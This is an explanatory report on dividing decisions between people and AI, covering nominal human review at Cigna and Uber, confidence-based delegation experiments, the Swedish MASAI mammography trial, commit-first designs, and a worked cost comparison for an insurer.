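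Rare but very serious errors are a more practical reason to keep human review, since it can pay for itself even when it lowers average accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that one decision in 10,000 causes a loss of $5 million, so the expected loss is $500 per decision. If a review costs $5, it pays for itself when the reviewer catches 1 per cent of these errors, provided that she does not introduce expensive errors of her own. An employer could therefore reasonably pay for a reviewer who misses 99 of every 100 such errors, but could not reasonably treat her as the main safeguard or blame her for the ones she misses.

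### How common is nominal control?

Case reports are good evidence that humans are sometimes in charge in name only, and of how this happens. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if Cigna's records are accurate, its doctors did not properly review most of those 300,000 claims. This conclusion holds even though nobody knows how many of the refusals were wrong.

The same reports cannot show how often human oversight fails. Investigators studied the Uber crash because someone died, and they would have had no crash to study if the operator had braked in time. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many dangerous mistakes the software made and how many of those mistakes an operator corrected. Elish chose accidents that were already well known, and Green counted policies rather than the decisions people made under them.

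Figures from appeals are misleading for a similar reason. After the PXDX investigation, ProPublica also reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that highlighted a different group of refusals, about 80 per cent of which were overturned. Such figures usually cover only the refusals that people contested, and people are more likely to contest a refusal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower.

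Employers could often measure this themselves. Cigna's spreadsheets recorded how many claims each doctor cleared, and Uber's cameras recorded where its operators were looking. Outsiders saw the spreadsheets only because journalists obtained them, and they would not have seen the recordings if Herzberg had not died.

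## Trials and proposals for other divisions of labour

A doctor cannot review a claim in 1.2 seconds, but her employer could send her fewer claims and give her more time for each. Researchers have tested or proposed four alternatives to the co-pilot arrangement. The AI can decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people, give an opinion that the person does not see, show its answer only after the person has committed to one, or show the steps behind its answer. Employers can also combine these alternatives.

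### Delegating by confidence

The simplest way to split the work is to let the AI decide when it is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how confident it should be. Their rule requires a calibrated AI, which means that of all the statements it rates as 80 per cent likely to be true, 80 per cent are true. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true and decides alone, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. The rule is:

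the AI decides if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise a person sees x and decides

The rule gives cases to the AI only where people use its advice badly, because someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than the AI.

To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

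| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

By this estimate, people should decide only when the AI's probability is between 33 and 69 per cent. In September 2024, the researchers tested this rule and four other arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

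| Arrangement | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| Person sees the AI's probability and decides | 72.3% | 45 |
| Person sees one of three broad probability levels and decides | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides confident cases; person sees its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 |

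GPT-4o alone was right 73.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the co-pilot arrangement in the second row. Dividing the statements between people and the AI did better than either and used less than half the human time. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made no significant difference. Most of the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI decided each statement, and very little came from having both work on the same one.

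The participants' main mistake was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' underuse of the AI's probability would add only 0.1. In the earlier radiology experiment with patient histories, professionals mainly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves.

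An August 2026 version of the paper includes a calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4 per cent of the time with web access. The rule would still send people 13.9 per cent of statements, but their help would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people instead decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. This prediction assumes people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The assumption has some support, since predictions made in the same way for the second experiment were within 1.6 points of the results.

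The rule may favour people more in other jobs. The participants were amateurs checking facts that a search engine could often find, whereas a claims examiner can learn things by phone that are not in the file. The experiment also counted every error equally, but an insurer would have to weight wrongful refusals and overpayments by what they cost.

### Sorting mammograms

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which ones need a second reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the software's findings while reading. A person therefore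 still judged every mammogram, and the software determined only how many radiologists read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading in 2021 and 2022. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44 per cent less reading to do.

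| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome, because a system that saved work by missing cancers would produce more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore narrowly met this standard but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

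The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from screening finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should provide better evidence, since earlier diagnosis now would leave fewer cancers to find then. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that later rounds and cost-effectiveness still need study.

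MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a different division of labour can save expert time without a loss of quality. But the AI both sorted the mammograms and marked findings on screen, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A hospital that copied only the sorting might save the same work but find fewer cancers.

The results also depend on how well the software sorts examinations. In a Norwegian comparison, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer. A better version may therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers without helping much with those that screening misses.

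### An opinion the person does not see

Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's score, so it could influence them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading. The study also found that one radiologist plus the AI was no worse at detecting cancer than two radiologists.

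Hiding the AI's opinion stops the radiologist from copying it, so agreement between the two is better evidence that they are right. Their errors are still not fully independent, because both may miss a tumour that is faint on the image. Separate opinions also take more work than a co-pilot, since the person has to reach an answer without help and someone has to settle the disagreements. Screening programmes that already pay for two readers can use AI in place of one, but an insurer with one examiner per claim would have to add a step.

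### Committing to an answer first

An easier way to protect a person's independence is to show her the AI's answer only after she has given her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Depending on the form, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

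People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not. Mitchell and colleagues accept that users may dislike systems that protect their judgement. A software company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the protection.

Medical trials suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who started with the AI's opinion, though the difference was not significant. In the kidney trial, where doctors also answered first, bad advice rarely misled them, but they often kept wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. Committing to an answer may make people defend it, but the trial had no group that saw the advice first,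 so it cannot show whether this happened.

The time this adds depends on how long it takes to form a view. The claims examiner would have to go back to reading each file for 25 minutes before forming her own. A claim would then take 55 minutes instead of 30, and the insurer would lose most of the time it had bought the system to save. She could write down a quick guess instead, but a guess made without reading the file would add little information. Committing first is therefore most practical when a case can be examined quickly, as with an X-ray, or when the employer reserves it for a few difficult cases.

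### Showing the steps

When an agent makes dozens of choices before it produces a result, the user has no single answer to commit to. *Agentic Path Maps* (Weld, 2026) reports a study of software that shows users the paths an agent did not take. The 48 participants rarely considered alternatives on their own while working on data analysis, but they relied on the AI less when the software displayed alternatives.

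This could help with the problem in Anthropic's trial, where analysts mostly followed an agent's randomly chosen preferences. An analyst who sees that a different measure of productivity would reverse the recommendation has a reason to think about which measure to use. But the agent or its designer must choose which alternatives to show, and a user may assume there are no others. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article and so a weak source, says that this study and one from Google DeepMind both found extra review time or mental effort.

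Another approach is to show which documents the AI used. Office chatbots usually search a company's files and answer from what they find, so their answers can be accurate but based on the wrong material. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that displays the company's files as a map, with a block for each topic and a dot for each item. When the user asks a question, the map highlights the items the chatbot retrieved and leaves the others visible. The user can then drag a group of files into the chat to have the chatbot use those instead.

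Suppose an examiner asks whether a policy covers a slow leak, and the chatbot answers from last year's policy documents. The answer might match its sources, so checking its citations would not reveal the mistake. But she could see on the map that the current documents are not highlighted. Like the head-up displays that Litt recommends, the map gives her information she can judge for herself.

Fourteen people compared the prototype with an ordinary chatbot, using invented data about a fictional company. The map helped them notice when the context was wrong and correct it. It helped less with checking the answers, and people's trust in the AI's summaries of each topic was also a problem. The study was small and mainly qualitative, so it can show that the design is workable but not how many errors it would prevent in an office.

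In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose a larger research programme to build "white-box agents", which reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people can step in during the work. They argue that these agents require different training data. Software developers have published vast numbers of code repositories that record each revision, but law, medicine and many sciences have few comparable records of how people reached a finished product.

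To explain why visible steps matter, Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI learned to produce finished programs that only a machine could read. Programmers could use or reject such a program, but not edit it or learn from it. Unger and Narayanan think such AI would replace programmers instead of making them more capable, and that many other professions now face something similar.

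They also want agents fast enough for real-time work, since an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question is more like a contractor than a partner. Their essay sets out a research agenda and does not report a trial of a white-box agent. They acknowledge that companies are already collecting records of how people work in order to automate that work. Companies could use the same data to train an agent that explains each step to a lawyer or one that replaces her. Even a truthful record of an agent's steps may be too long to read, as Anthropic's employees found.

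One way to limit the reading is to involve people only at certain points. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and end. This arrangement can still limit people's control, because the agent's choices in between can shape the result, as they did in Anthropic's trial.

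### Remedies for inattentive overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than a dozen remedies for software developers and employers. They tested none of them, but several have evidence of varying strength from other sources.

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment first | The user records a decision before seeing the AI's | Reduced overreliance in an experiment; users disliked it |
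| Probing questions | Before an important approval, the software asks what evidence would change the user's mind | A similar idea, the "provocations" that Drosos and colleagues studied, could prompt critical thinking |
| Alternatives | The user chooses between options instead of approving one | Weld's study found less overreliance when software showed alternatives after the agent had finished |
| Planted errors | The employer adds known mistakes and counts how many the user catches | Measures attention directly, but does not itself restore it |
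| Rotation and breaks | Users change tasks, or alternate between working with and without AI | Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect |
| Practice without AI | Users regularly do the underlying task unaided | Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect; airlines use a similar approach |

Practising without AI would only slightly reduce the number of claims the examiner finishes. If she decided one claim a day unaided, it would take her an hour and leave time for 14 others, so she would finish 15 claims instead of 16. This evidence doesn't show whether one a day would be enough to keep her skill.

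Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as approvals that get faster while the work gets harder. They warn that employers could use the same data to judge staff, and that staff may change their behaviour to score well. An examiner who knows that the software times her could leave each file open for five minutes without reading it. Their proposals on job design address the cause more directly. Employers would stop rewarding output alone, and people would not approve an agent's work if they benefit from its approval. An agent's user is usually also its overseer, so separating the two roles would require more staff.

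### A worked choice for an insurer

The best arrangement for a workplace depends on error rates, costs and what only the human knows. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 claims to approve or refuse. The AI marks 800 as clear and 200 as doubtful. It misjudges 1 per cent of the clear claims and 20 per cent of the doubtful ones.

The figures in this example are invented. An examiner working alone takes an hour per claim and gets 3 per cent of the clear claims and 10 per cent of the doubtful ones wrong. She does better than the AI on doubtful claims because she phones the claimants, and the AI has no record of the calls. When she only reviews the AI's draft, she spends five minutes and does not phone. She catches a quarter of the AI's errors on clear claims and 40 per cent on doubtful ones, but also introduces errors into 1 per cent of the correct clear drafts and 3 per cent of the correct doubtful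 ones. Her time costs $50 an hour, and each error costs $1,000 on average.

| Arrangement | Errors | Examiners' hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 48 | 0 | $48,000 |
| Examiner decides everything without AI | 44 | 1,000 | $94,000 |
| Examiner reviews every draft | 43 | 83 | $46,900 |
| AI decides clear claims; examiner reviews drafts of doubtful ones | 37 | 17 | $37,600 |
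| AI decides clear claims; examiner decides doubtful ones without AI | 28 | 200 | $38,000 |
| AI decides clear claims; examiner and AI decide doubtful ones separately, and a second examiner settles disagreements | 17 | 252 | $29,800 |

The co-pilot arrangement, in the third row, is barely cheaper than the AI alone. On the clear claims, the examiner corrects two errors but introduces about eight. The last arrangement is the cheapest because she doesn't handle those claims and has time to phone about the doubtful ones. She also has to decide before she can see the AI's answer.

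Three of these assumptions matter most. The first is the cost of an error. If that cost were below about $600, the extra hours would not be worth paying for, and the insurer should have her review drafts of the doubtful claims instead.

The last row also assumes that the examiner's errors are unrelated to the AI's, so that both are wrong about only 4 of the 200 doubtful claims. If they trusted the same misleading reports from plumbers and were both wrong about 16, the total cost would rise to about $38,200, and the second opinion would no longer pay for itself.

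The examiner's advantage depends on the phone calls. If the AI could question claimants too, and its error rate on doubtful claims fell to 8 per cent, letting it decide every claim would cost $24,000. Keeping the two examiners would cost about $24,500, even if their errors were still unrelated to the AI's. Accountability or the fear of a rare, very expensive mistake might justify the extra $500.

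Under the cheapest arrangement in the table, examiners have real control over the doubtful claims and none over the other 800. The insurer would have to check that the claims the AI marks as clear really are clear. It could give examiners a random 20 of the 800 to decide without seeing the AI's decisions, at a cost of about $1,000. A second examiner would settle any disagreements. After 10,000 claims, the sample would contain 200 clear ones, and the insurer should expect about two AI errors. If it found ten, the AI's error rate on clear claims would probably be nearer 5 per cent than 1, and the insurer should send more of those claims to people. The sample would also keep examiners familiar with ordinary burst-pipe claims.
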